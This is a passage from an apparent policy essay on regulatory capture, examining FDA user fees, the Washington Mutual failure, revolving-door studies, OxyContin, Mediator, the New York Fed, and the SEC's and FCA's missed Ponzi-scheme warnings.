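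Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that quicker access to drugs under the early user fee laws had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety had taken at most 56,000. That maximum is doubtful, because Graham's estimates for Vioxx alone imply at least 26,000 deaths, or 130,000 years of life if each victim lost five. But a slower FDA would probably have approved Vioxx too, so it would be unfair to attribute all of those lost years to the laws.

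Regulators can keep the benefits of speed without a rigid deadline. If the harm comes from rushing to meet the deadline, giving reviewers a few more weeks on a doubtful drug would reduce it, and the delay would do patients little harm. The extension in the proposed agreement could allow this if officials feel free to use it.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, specialised in mortgages and increasingly in risky ones. In September 2008 its customers withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days. The OTS closed the bank on the 25th, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. This was the largest bank failure in American history, though the sale spared the deposit insurance fund any loss.

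In *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC found that the bank had supplied 12 to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue between 2003 and 2008. Without that money, the agency would have had to cut staff or charge every other savings bank more.

OTS examiners saw what was wrong with the bank. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011), in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that they recorded between 2004 and 2008, many of them in its lending. Healthy banks also have unresolved findings, so the number alone proves little. It is more damning that examiners repeated many of the same criticisms year after year while the bank's overall rating stayed at 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which meant they rated it fundamentally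 sound.

The OTS lowered the rating to 3 only in February 2008, after heavy losses had begun. It never took formal enforcement action over the bank's lending. On 7 September 2008, less than three weeks before the bank failed, the two agreed to a private memorandum of understanding. John Reich, the OTS's director, had told the bank's chief executive in July that an outsider would probably be surprised that they did not already have one.

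The FDIC, which insured the deposits, was more worried. In 2006 it asked to examine the bank's loan files, and the OTS refused. Under an agreement between the regulators, the FDIC first had to show that a bank posed a heightened risk, but it needed the files to show that, and the OTS's good rating of the bank weakened the FDIC's case. In 2008 the FDIC pressed for a rating of 4, which would have identified Washington Mutual as a troubled bank. When Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chair, proposed in August to look for possible buyers, Reich complained to a colleague of "the continuing audacity of this woman". The OTS resisted the rating of 4 until 18 September, a week before it closed the bank.

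Reich also called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent", which suggests that the OTS saw the bank partly as a client. But the OTS may have had other reasons for leniency besides fees. Its officials told the inspectors general that it was hard to criticise the bank's strategy while the bank was profitable and most borrowers were still paying. The agency was also lenient with firms that paid it less. In May 2008 one of its regional directors let IndyMac, a mortgage lender about a tenth of Washington Mutual's size, backdate $18 million of new capital to appear stronger than it was. IndyMac failed two months later.

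### How banks could choose their regulator

An American bank's main regulator depends on its charter. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while a bank with a state charter answers to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A savings bank with a federal charter answered to the OTS. A bank could apply to change its charter and keep much the same business, so Washington Mutual could have left the OTS without moving from Seattle.

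The OTS and the OCC both got their income from fees paid by the banks they supervised, so each gained when a bank moved to it and lost when one left. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS. A regulator funded this way can lose a bank by being strict, even if it never discusses money with the bank's managers. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), the Federal Reserve economist Marcelo Rezende found that banks tended to get better ratings after they switched, as one would expect if regulators were competing for them.

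Regulators are hard to compare fairly because banks that choose a lenient one may differ from other banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. The bank cannot choose who comes, and both sets of examiners use the same five-point scale.

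Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the states partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. The states' leniency appears to have done harm, because where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

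Agarwal and colleagues traced state regulators' greater leniency mainly to their greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. Fees could also have produced this pattern, since state regulators charge banks for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not charge these banks for examinations. But the study found no support for the idea that state officials were serving their own interests. Sparing a local bank to protect jobs may be a mistake, but it is a different problem from sparing the bank to keep its fees.

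In 2010, Congress made it harder for banks to avoid enforcement by switching regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and generally barred a bank from changing its charter while it was under a serious enforcement order.

### Are fees to blame?

Industry money alone does not seem to make regulators lenient. The FDIC is also funded by banks, but it was not lenient with Washington Mutual. Its funding came from insurance premiums, which Washington Mutual had to pay whichever charter it held. The FDIC also had to cover the losses when a bank failed, so leniency could cost it far more than any bank paid.

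The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another counterexample, recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, yet the nuclear industry has long complained that it is too strict. Reactor owners have no rival federal agency to turn to. Similarly, Steven Grossman, a consultant on drug regulation, says in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the FDA's fee "does not buy yes" but does pay for a timely review.

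These cases suggest that fees are most dangerous when one firm pays a large share of them and can switch to another regulator, as Washington Mutual could. Fees that a whole industry must pay carry less of that risk, though the industry can still influence how the regulator spends them.

Public funding also carries risks, because a legislature can give an agency too little money. The FDA's food programme gets almost no money from industry. In October 2021 a former Abbott employee sent the FDA a detailed complaint about falsified records and poor hygiene at the company's infant formula factory in Michigan. The FDA did not begin an inspection until the end of January 2022. Its commissioner, Robert Califf, conceded to Congress that the agency had been too slow and asked for more money for food safety.

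## Staff careers, outside experts and shared outlook

Fees can give a whole agency a reason to please an industry, but individual officials may also have their own reasons. Many hope to work for the companies they regulate, and some already have. The outside experts who advise an agency often consult for the same companies. Even officials with no such ties may spend so much time with people in an industry that they come to see its problems as those people do.

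### Two predictions about the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. The usual worry is that officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. Some economists predict instead that the prospect of such a job gives ambitious officials a reason to be strict, because a firm that needs someone who knows the rules will look for an official who has applied them skilfully.

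The right prediction depends on what employers want. A firm that hopes to influence its new employee's former colleagues will value friendliness, while one that wants expertise will value competence. In *The revolving door*, the legal scholar Wentong Zheng suggests another reason for officials to be strict. Those who plan to sell compliance advice gain from demanding regulation, because more companies then need the advice.

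### What the studies found

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal prosecutors also took up the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

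SEC lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages than the others but were otherwise no tougher. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. Compared with joining a firm in the middle of the range for such work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But among lawyers who left for these specialist firms, those based in Washington were weaker on some measures, as were those whose new firm employed many former SEC staff.

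The study covers only cases that the SEC had already decided to file. A lawyer might well favour a future employer by not bringing a case, and the SEC does not publish the cases it never brought. Suppose a lawyer wins 20% more than colleagues do in nine cases and quietly drops a tenth that involves a future employer's client. The lawyer would appear 20% tougher than average in the data, but the true figure would be 8% if the dropped case were counted as zero.

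Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives. In the quarter after such a hire, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. The firms also borrowed less. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after the hire, but their data covered only public enforcement, and bank supervisors do much of their work in private. Firms may also hire former regulators because they have already decided to become safer, perhaps at a regulator's request, so the new executives may not have caused the drop in risk.

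The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to join law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about a million applications. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or roughly one extra patent for every ten applications. The result held when the researchers compared how the same examiner treated different firms, so it isn't just that lenient examiners are more likely to leave. Examiners also couldn't easily have picked out good applications from favoured firms, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field.

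The patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that they were worse. That makes it less likely that examiners approved more of a firm's patents, and later joined it, simply because the firm did good work. Examiners were also more generous to other firms near the one that eventually hired them, and to firms near their old university. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. These patterns are consistent with examiners trying to improve their job prospects in places where they would like to live.

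There is less evidence on drug reviewers. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, then both at Oregon Health & Science University, traced 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. The study did not examine the reviewers' decisions, and it found no impropriety. In The Scientist's *Q&A*, Prasad worried that the prospect of an industry job might make reviewers "want to be agreeable, to get along, to move things through".

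Yang's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The FDA Revolving Door*, examined FDA decisions by linking 724 reviewers to 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. Drugs approved by supervisors who later joined the industry had more reports of harm once on sale. Junior reviewers who later left took longer over their reviews, which Yang interprets as extra effort to impress employers. However, reports of harm are a rough measure of a bad approval because they also depend on how many people take a drug and, as with Vioxx, how much publicity it gets.

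### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies look back at how officials behaved before they left. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, instead studied people still in government. American officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on a client's behalf for a year after leaving. Payroll records showed salaries clustering just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC. They estimate that 49% of staff at such agencies respond to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay to stay below the threshold.

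The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold then increased their enforcement. If they did so because the rule limited their outside job options, those options had probably been making them more lenient.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict deHaan's for the same agency. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed cases once the SEC had filed them, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement the lawyers did. A lawyer could bring fewer cases and still fight them hard, which would impress a future employer without making too many enemies. The lawyers who left in the earlier study may also have been more capable than those who stayed, although deHaan and colleagues tried to allow for this.

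A newer study by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, one of whom also worked on the payroll study, found that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who don't, and oversee more rules and more complex ones. They may hold busier posts, so the higher number of actions does not show that they were stricter with their future employers.

The work also differs between agencies. An SEC lawyer fights one big public case against opposing lawyers who can judge the performance. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC have no reason to want a weak agency, because they would lose business. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that supervisors barely check, and the firm on the other side wants the patent granted. On this evidence, favours are most likely where officials make many decisions that few people see and one firm gains directly from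 each. Few people see a decision not to pursue a safety signal, so the patent finding may be a better guide to delay than the finding about SEC trials.

### OxyContin

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. The label said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. No clinical study supported the statement. In a 2009 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, the physician Art Van Zee reported that the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, had found in its own 1995 tests that a person could extract 68% of the oxycodone from a tablet by crushing it.

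OxyContin's annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. In July 2001, after reports of widespread abuse and overdoses, the FDA removed the sentence and added a boxed warning. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and admitted that some employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had promoted it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other opioids.

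Curtis Wright, the medical officer who led the FDA's review, left the agency, worked briefly for another drug company and was at Purdue by the end of 1998. The journalist Patrick Radden Keefe reports in *Empire of Pain* (2021) that, according to federal prosecutors, Purdue employees took a room near Wright's office and spent several days helping to write the reviews of their own application.

Such help was improper for an independent review, but it does not prove that the sentence on abuse was included in exchange for a job. It is unclear who first proposed the sentence, and no evidence has emerged that Wright and Purdue discussed employment before the approval. Wright's review was also partly unfavourable, concluding that OxyContin had shown no significant advantage over ordinary oxycodone except that patients took it less often. FDA officials later told GAO they had believed that a slow-release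 drug would give less of a rush and so attract less abuse, and had not foreseen how widely people would crush the tablets.

Purdue's effort to influence the review is fairly well documented, but the test that Carpenter and Moss propose also requires evidence that the FDA would otherwise have refused the sentence, and that is missing. Wright's career also cannot explain why the sentence stayed on the label until 2001, years after Wright had left. The more basic failure was that the FDA let a company print an untested belief on the label of an addictive drug, where salespeople could use it.

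### Mediator

In France, the conflicts of interest lasted through years of warnings. The drug company Servier began selling Mediator (benfluorex) in 1976, officially for diabetes or high blood fats, though many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. The body turns benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. Both drugs left the market in 1997 after doctors linked them to damaged heart valves.

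The French drug agency had several reasons to look again at Mediator. In 1995 France had banned pharmacists from preparing benfluorex themselves, but left Mediator, Servier's benfluorex tablet, on sale. In 1998 three doctors from the national health insurance system wrote to the agency about the drug. A cardiologist in Marseille reported a case of valve damage the following year, and Spanish doctors published another in 2003. Servier soon stopped selling it in Spain and Italy, but continued in France.

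Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began to suspect Mediator, the brand name of benfluorex, in 2007 after seeing patients who had taken it. In a small study, she and her colleagues compared 27 patients who had unexplained leaks in a heart valve with 54 similar patients who did not. Nineteen of the 27 had taken benfluorex, compared with three of the 54. The health insurer then checked the records of about a million people with diabetes and found that those on benfluorex were around three times as likely to go to hospital with leaking valves. The agency suspended sales in November 2009.

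About five million people had taken Mediator. Estimates of how many it killed range from 500 to around 2,000. Servier persuaded a court to have the subtitle *How Many Deaths?* removed from Frachon's 2010 book, but an appeal court later restored it.

France's social affairs inspectorate concluded in January 2011 that the agency should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999. Several of the agency's expert advisers had also worked for Servier, and the company paid a former head of the agency's drug evaluation more than €1 million in the years after that official left. The inspectors described the agency as structurally and culturally in a conflict of interest, because it worked so closely with companies that they in effect made decisions together. They also found that the system gave the benefit of the doubt to companies instead of patients. In terms of the threshold formula, the agency had required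 far too high a probability of harm before withdrawing a drug with modest benefits.

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier and the drug agency of causing deaths and injuries through negligence, and also convicted Servier of aggravated deception. It fined Servier €2.7 million and the agency €303,000, which the agency accepted. In December 2023 an appeal court raised Servier's fine to more than €9 million, added a conviction for fraud, and ordered the company to repay about €415 million to health insurers. Servier denied deceiving anyone and said it would take the case to France's highest court.

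Servier's conviction for deception complicates the case for regulatory capture, because it makes the agency partly a victim. But Servier could not hide what other doctors had published about norfenfluramine. *Prescrire*, a French medical journal that takes no money from drug companies, had criticised Mediator for years before 2009. Independent doctors could see grounds for concern while experts with industry ties were advising the agency. This makes it more likely that those ties mattered, although it does not show that any particular expert changed an opinion for money.

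### How cultural capture works

The French inspectors' word "culturally" suggests influence without payment. Kwak (2014), a law professor, calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. Regulators come to share the industry's way of seeing a problem, without bribes or promises. Kwak describes three ways this can happen.

People trust those they see as members of their own group. In experiments, they give more money to group members even when researchers assigned the groups at random. Bank supervisors have often studied and worked alongside bankers. Before 2010, no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main job. When staff from the new consumer bureau visited a large financial institution that year, an executive mistook a member of another regulator's team for bureau staff, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

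Status has a similar effect. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had great wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel-winning economists. An official who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model might defer to people who seemed to understand it, or agree in order to look sophisticated.

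Finally, people dislike disappointing those they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when a productive colleague could see them from behind, but only if the two often shared shifts. Regulators mostly meet people from the industry. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

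None of this need make officials insincere. According to Kwak, many financial regulators before 2008 genuinely believed that freer markets would benefit the public.

### The New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly staff. They said the organisation prized consensus, people feared contradicting their superiors, and examiners deferred too much to banks. One employee said that within three weeks of starting they had seen "the capture set in". Beim recommended hiring more outspoken people and encouraging them to disagree. The report was confidential, but the official inquiry into the crisis published it in 2011.

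Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed that October in a new group of specialist examiners and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made some of the recordings public in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, a colleague worried that pressing too hard might discourage the bank from telling them about such things in future.

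Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors at the New York Fed pressed her to change this finding and that she was fired because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her for poor performance. Goldman said it had policies on conflicts. A judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance Goldman had allegedly breached was not a law or regulation, so the court never decided whose account was true.

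The recordings show deference, but they come from one team at one bank, and the person who made them was in a dispute with her managers. The supervisor's worry about discouraging disclosure also had some basis, because examiners depend on banks for information. Dudley told senators in November 2014 that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a cop on the beat. That is a defensible view of supervision, but it is also the sort of self-image that Kwak thinks affects decisions, since someone who sees the job as keeping the building safe with the owner's help will be slower to accuse the owner.

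### Telling shared outlook from honest agreement

Officials who agree with an industry may have absorbed its outlook or may have found its arguments convincing. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. Because the theory can explain any agreement between regulators and firms, it is weak grounds for an accusation. Critics could apply it just as easily to environmental officials who agree with campaigners.

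In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to measure how closely supervisors identify with the financial sector, using an anonymous survey at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets regulator. They asked, for instance, whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it somewhat more, and those who identified with it more reported doing their jobs less well. The second link disappeared among people who also identified strongly with being a supervisor.

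The study shows that such feelings exist and that researchers can measure them, but the evidence that they matter is weak. The correlation between years in finance and identifying with it was 0.17, so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Supervisors rated their own performance by guessing how their boss would rate it. These ratings may miss leniency, since a supervisor can complete every assigned task and still be too lenient with banks.

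An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could give supervisors the same argument about a bank's risks, telling half that it came from the bank and half that it came from a consumer group. If supervisors found the argument more convincing when it was attributed to the bank, its merits could not explain the difference, although the bank's reputation for expertise might. To separate the effect of that reputation from the effect of a shared outlook, researchers could use an argument that requires no inside knowledge. Agencies could also move examiners between banks at random and see whether they became more lenient the longer they stayed at one.

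A ProMarket article reports that none of the SEC enforcement managers in post in January 2020 had worked for the law firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, and that none of the enforcement lawyers it identified from 2015 had left to do such work. The SEC's lawyers may therefore know the defence side much better than the side that represents investors, although pay and the type of work could explain their career choices.

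### Cooling-off periods, disclosure and recusal

A cooling-off period limits what officials may do for some time after they leave. The American version mainly restricts their contact with the government, not where they work. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement who joined Kirkland & Ellis, could not appear before the agency for a year but could still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes. Such a rule protects an agency from lobbying by its former staff. It does less to stop serving officials from pleasing a future employer, and it would not have kept Wright from working for Purdue.

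Stricter rules also deter some people from working in government. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These estimates depend on the assumptions of an economic model. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their salaries below the threshold. A complete ban on industry jobs would probably deter many more people. It would also deprive companies of useful staff. Yang found that firms employing more experienced former FDA reviewers later produced drugs with fewer reports of harm.

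Agencies need people from industry too. About half of Dutch financial supervisors came from the financial sector. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who led the FDA's drug centre until January 2025, had come from Pfizer and returned there as chief medical officer, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that criticised the move. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had promised to close the revolving door, but in July 2025 the government gave her FDA post to George Tidmarsh, another pharmaceutical executive, as Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close* (2025) reported. Deciding whether to hire from industry would be harder still in a field such as AI, where companies employ many of the experts.

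Requiring experts to disclose conflicts of interest loses less expertise than excluding them, but it leaves the conflicts in place. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated how much money was in a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. After the scandal over the drug Mediator, France required companies to publish their payments to doctors. This helps journalists and researchers find ties between doctors and companies, but patients can do little with the information.

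Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest take no part in a decision, is more direct and could have a large effect on expert committees. When the FDA's advisers considered Vioxx in February 2005, they voted 17 to 15 that it could return to the market. According to the *New York Times*, ten of the 32 had recently consulted for makers of Vioxx or its rivals, and nine of those ten voted in favour. Without them, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against. The ten may have been specialists who saw how much the drugs helped their patients, so the figures do not show that money changed their votes. But the FDA could have kept most of their expertise by hearing their evidence and leaving the vote to others.

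The same approach could work for staff. Officials could step aside from matters involving any company they are discussing a job with, as American law already requires, and wait several years before joining a company whose product they approved. These rules would affect fewer people than a general ban, but they would miss some favoritism, because patent examiners were also generous to nearby firms that never hired them.

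## Warnings that reached the regulator and were not understood

David Graham and Andrew Mosholder understood their evidence and argued with their superiors at the FDA about what to do with it. In other cases, outsiders sent a regulator good evidence of danger, but the officials who read it did not understand it. The largest such case is Bernard Madoff's fraud, which the SEC missed for 16 years although several people had described it to the agency in detail.

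### Six complaints about Madoff

Madoff ran a respected New York stockbroking firm. He also managed money for private clients and for "feeder funds", which collected it from other investors. He reported returns of about 15% a year with hardly a losing month. This part of the business was a Ponzi scheme. The trades on clients' statements were fictitious, and when clients withdrew money, Madoff paid them with other clients' money. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

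The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, spent eight months investigating how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. His team searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) reports that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008. The agency carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never confirmed his trades with anyone independent of him.

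The 1992 complaint was about an investment company that promised "100%" safe returns. The SEC suspected a Ponzi scheme and learned that the company had placed all its clients' money with Madoff. It made sure the clients got their money back, but did not ask whether Madoff had taken that money from somebody else. Examiners also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks the shares that American brokers hold, but they got them from Madoff instead of from DTC. Kotz thought a direct request to DTC would very probably have exposed the fraud that year.

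Later complaints came from a hedge fund manager, from an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million, and from a "concerned citizen" who added in 2008 that Madoff kept two sets of records. In 2004, SEC examiners inspecting another firm found emails in which that firm's staff explained why Madoff must be misrepresenting his trades. The most persistent critic was Harry Markopolos, who worked for a firm that sold a similar investment product. He wrote to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005.

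### Markopolos's arithmetic

Madoff said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies that together tracked the S&P 100 index. He said he then bought put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sold call options, which give the buyer any gains above a set level. His marketing material stated that the puts and the calls each covered the full value of the shares.

Markopolos checked whether enough options existed. His notes, which are in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), use prices from 2 May 2000, when the index closed at 776.75. One option covers 100 times the index, or $77,675 of shares, so Madoff needed about 90,000 calls and 90,000 puts if he was managing $7 billion. Investors on the Chicago exchange held a total of 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts on the index, so Madoff would have held 88% of the calls and 73% of the puts. Even at $3 billion, Markopolos's lowest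 estimate, he would have held 38% of the calls and 31% of the puts, and professional traders knew of nobody with a position that large. In March 2001 Markopolos passed on an estimate of more than $12 billion, which would have required about 154,000 of each, more than had existed the previous May.

The notes also showed that Madoff had reported only three losing months out of 87, while the market fell in 26. In August 1998 the S&P 500 dropped 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%.

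None of this proved that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. He might have been buying options privately from banks, although examiners had found emails in 2004 in which the senders considered this and concluded that he could not have found enough banks willing to trade. His returns might also have been real but dishonestly earned. Markopolos suggested that Madoff could be front-running, which means buying shares just before carrying out customers' large orders for them. In 2001 Markopolos told the SEC that he had suspicions but no hard evidence. By 2005 he was listing about 30 warning signs and calling a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

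### What the examiners checked

The two main suspicions, front-running and a Ponzi scheme, were easy to tell apart by checking whether other institutions had records of the shares. A front-runner really trades, so those records would exist, while a Ponzi scheme might have no shares at all. But the SEC looked almost entirely for front-running.

Two SEC offices examined Madoff at about the same time. The Washington office began more than six months after the hedge fund manager's complaint, and the New York office began about eight months after finding the emails. Neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it to one of the teams. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), a study by outside consultants, found that both teams lacked people with the expertise to recognise fraud. Some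 of the Washington examiners had never seen the complaint that prompted their work.

The Washington team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, for data on Madoff's trades. It never sent the letter, because reviewing the data would have taken too long. Managers then moved the team to a review of mutual funds, and nobody finished the examination. The New York office did write to Barclays, which Madoff had named as the bank that settled his trades. Barclays replied that his account there showed no recent transactions and that a British affiliate also dealt with him. An assistant director saw no need to follow this up, and the examiners said they never saw the reply.

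Markopolos's third submission led to an investigation in 2006. The staff, who were again inexperienced, spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They asked the brokers' association whether he held any options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and did not follow up. That May, Madoff gave them his DTC account number under oath, but nobody called DTC. He had expected them to call the following Monday and discover the fraud, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

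The consultants later did the check themselves. Madoff's paperwork for one feeder fund implied that the fund owned 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies on 26 January 2005. DTC's records for Madoff's entire firm showed 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many. If the examiners had done this check, Madoff could have replied that the rest were in Europe, where he claimed to do much of his trading, but the examiners would then have known what to ask for next.

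### Incompetence or capture

Kotz found no evidence that anyone who worked on these cases had a financial or other improper connection with Madoff that influenced the work. That finding covered Eric Swanson, an SEC official who later married Madoff's niece. Kotz also did not find that senior officials had interfered. Markopolos had feared corruption at the time, but he too attributed the failure to "systemic and structural incompetence" in *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009).

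The SEC had lost some old emails, and consultants could restore only some of them, so the search may have been incomplete. But the evidence points much more to confusion than to an effort to protect Madoff. Officials who wanted to protect him would hardly have drafted a request for his trading data or asked Barclays about his account.

Some staff did defer to Madoff. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told senators junior investigators were "too trusting" and that many people simply did not believe such a man could be running a Ponzi scheme. This resembles the effect of status that Kwak describes in work on cultural capture. But investors with a great deal to lose made the same mistake. Markopolos told the SEC about a London fund that asked to send in auditors, was refused, and invested more than $200 million anyway. Madoff's reputation seems to have swayed almost everyone, so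 the SEC's deference is weak evidence of a special tie between regulator and industry.

Several private firms looked at the same warning signs before 2008 and decided not to invest, although they had no power to demand Madoff's records. Hindsight therefore does not explain the criticism of the SEC. The SEC's examinations also made things worse, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the agency had looked at his business and found no fraud.

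### London Capital and Finance

London Capital and Finance (LCF) sold the public "mini-bonds", which are loans to a company and are hard to resell. It promised investors up to 8% a year and said it would lend their money to small businesses. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling of the Regulation* (2021), 11,625 people bought bonds worth more than £237 million. LCF collapsed in January 2019, and in 2024 a High Court judge found that it had been a Ponzi scheme.

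The FCA, Britain's markets regulator, had authorised LCF, but LCF did not need authorisation to issue its own bonds. LCF told the FCA that it had earned nothing in 2015 and 2016 from activities that did need authorisation. The authorisation was useful mainly as advertising, and many investors later said they would not have bought the bonds without it. The former judge Elizabeth Gloster investigated for the government, and her *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020) concluded that staff had wrongly treated the bonds as outside their concern. The FCA knew it was entitled to look at an authorised firm's unregulated business.

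One person called the FCA's contact centre at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns about LCF. On 22 July 2016 alone, the centre took three calls with serious allegations and passed none of them to supervisors. When a complaint did reach the supervisors in 2018, one of them noted that it was about unregulated activities and was "within risk tolerance". An anonymous letter did not lead to action either. The official handling LCF's application for wider permissions thought it was a matter for supervisors, and the supervisors thought it was mainly one for the police.

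Some of the centre's staff reassured callers instead. In January 2017 a woman over 70 asked about LCF because 8% "seems rather a lot". The call-handler told her that an authorised firm was unlikely to be running a scam, according to an extract from Gloster's findings in *Summary of Gloster Review of LCF/FCA Failure Released* (Damn Lies and Statistics, 2020). *Takeaways from the Gloster report* (Bond Review) reports that another call-handler urged a caller to be very cautious and raised the matter with supervisors, who replied that this was a mistake.

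The FCA's own advertising team also wrote to LCF about misleading promotions on six dates between January 2016 and August 2017, but treated each breach as a separate problem. The person who reviewed LCF's accounts for the application had no accountancy qualification. Of the two officials who finally recognised the danger in late 2018, one was a qualified accountant and the other had come from a law enforcement agency.

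The FCA had taken over about 50,000 firms from another regulator in 2014 and could not watch them all closely. Gloster accepted this but did not think it excused the failure. That seems right, since transferring a call takes very little effort. She blamed missing policies and poor training, which could both occur without LCF having any influence over the FCA.

The FCA accepted the nine recommendations Gloster made to it. Call-handlers should now refer reports of irregularities and not tell callers that a regulated firm's unregulated products are safe, according to Financial Institutions News' *Finals report on FCA supervision of LCF and Connaught make damning reading* (2020). The government also set up a compensation scheme for bondholders.

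### Patients' reports in Britain

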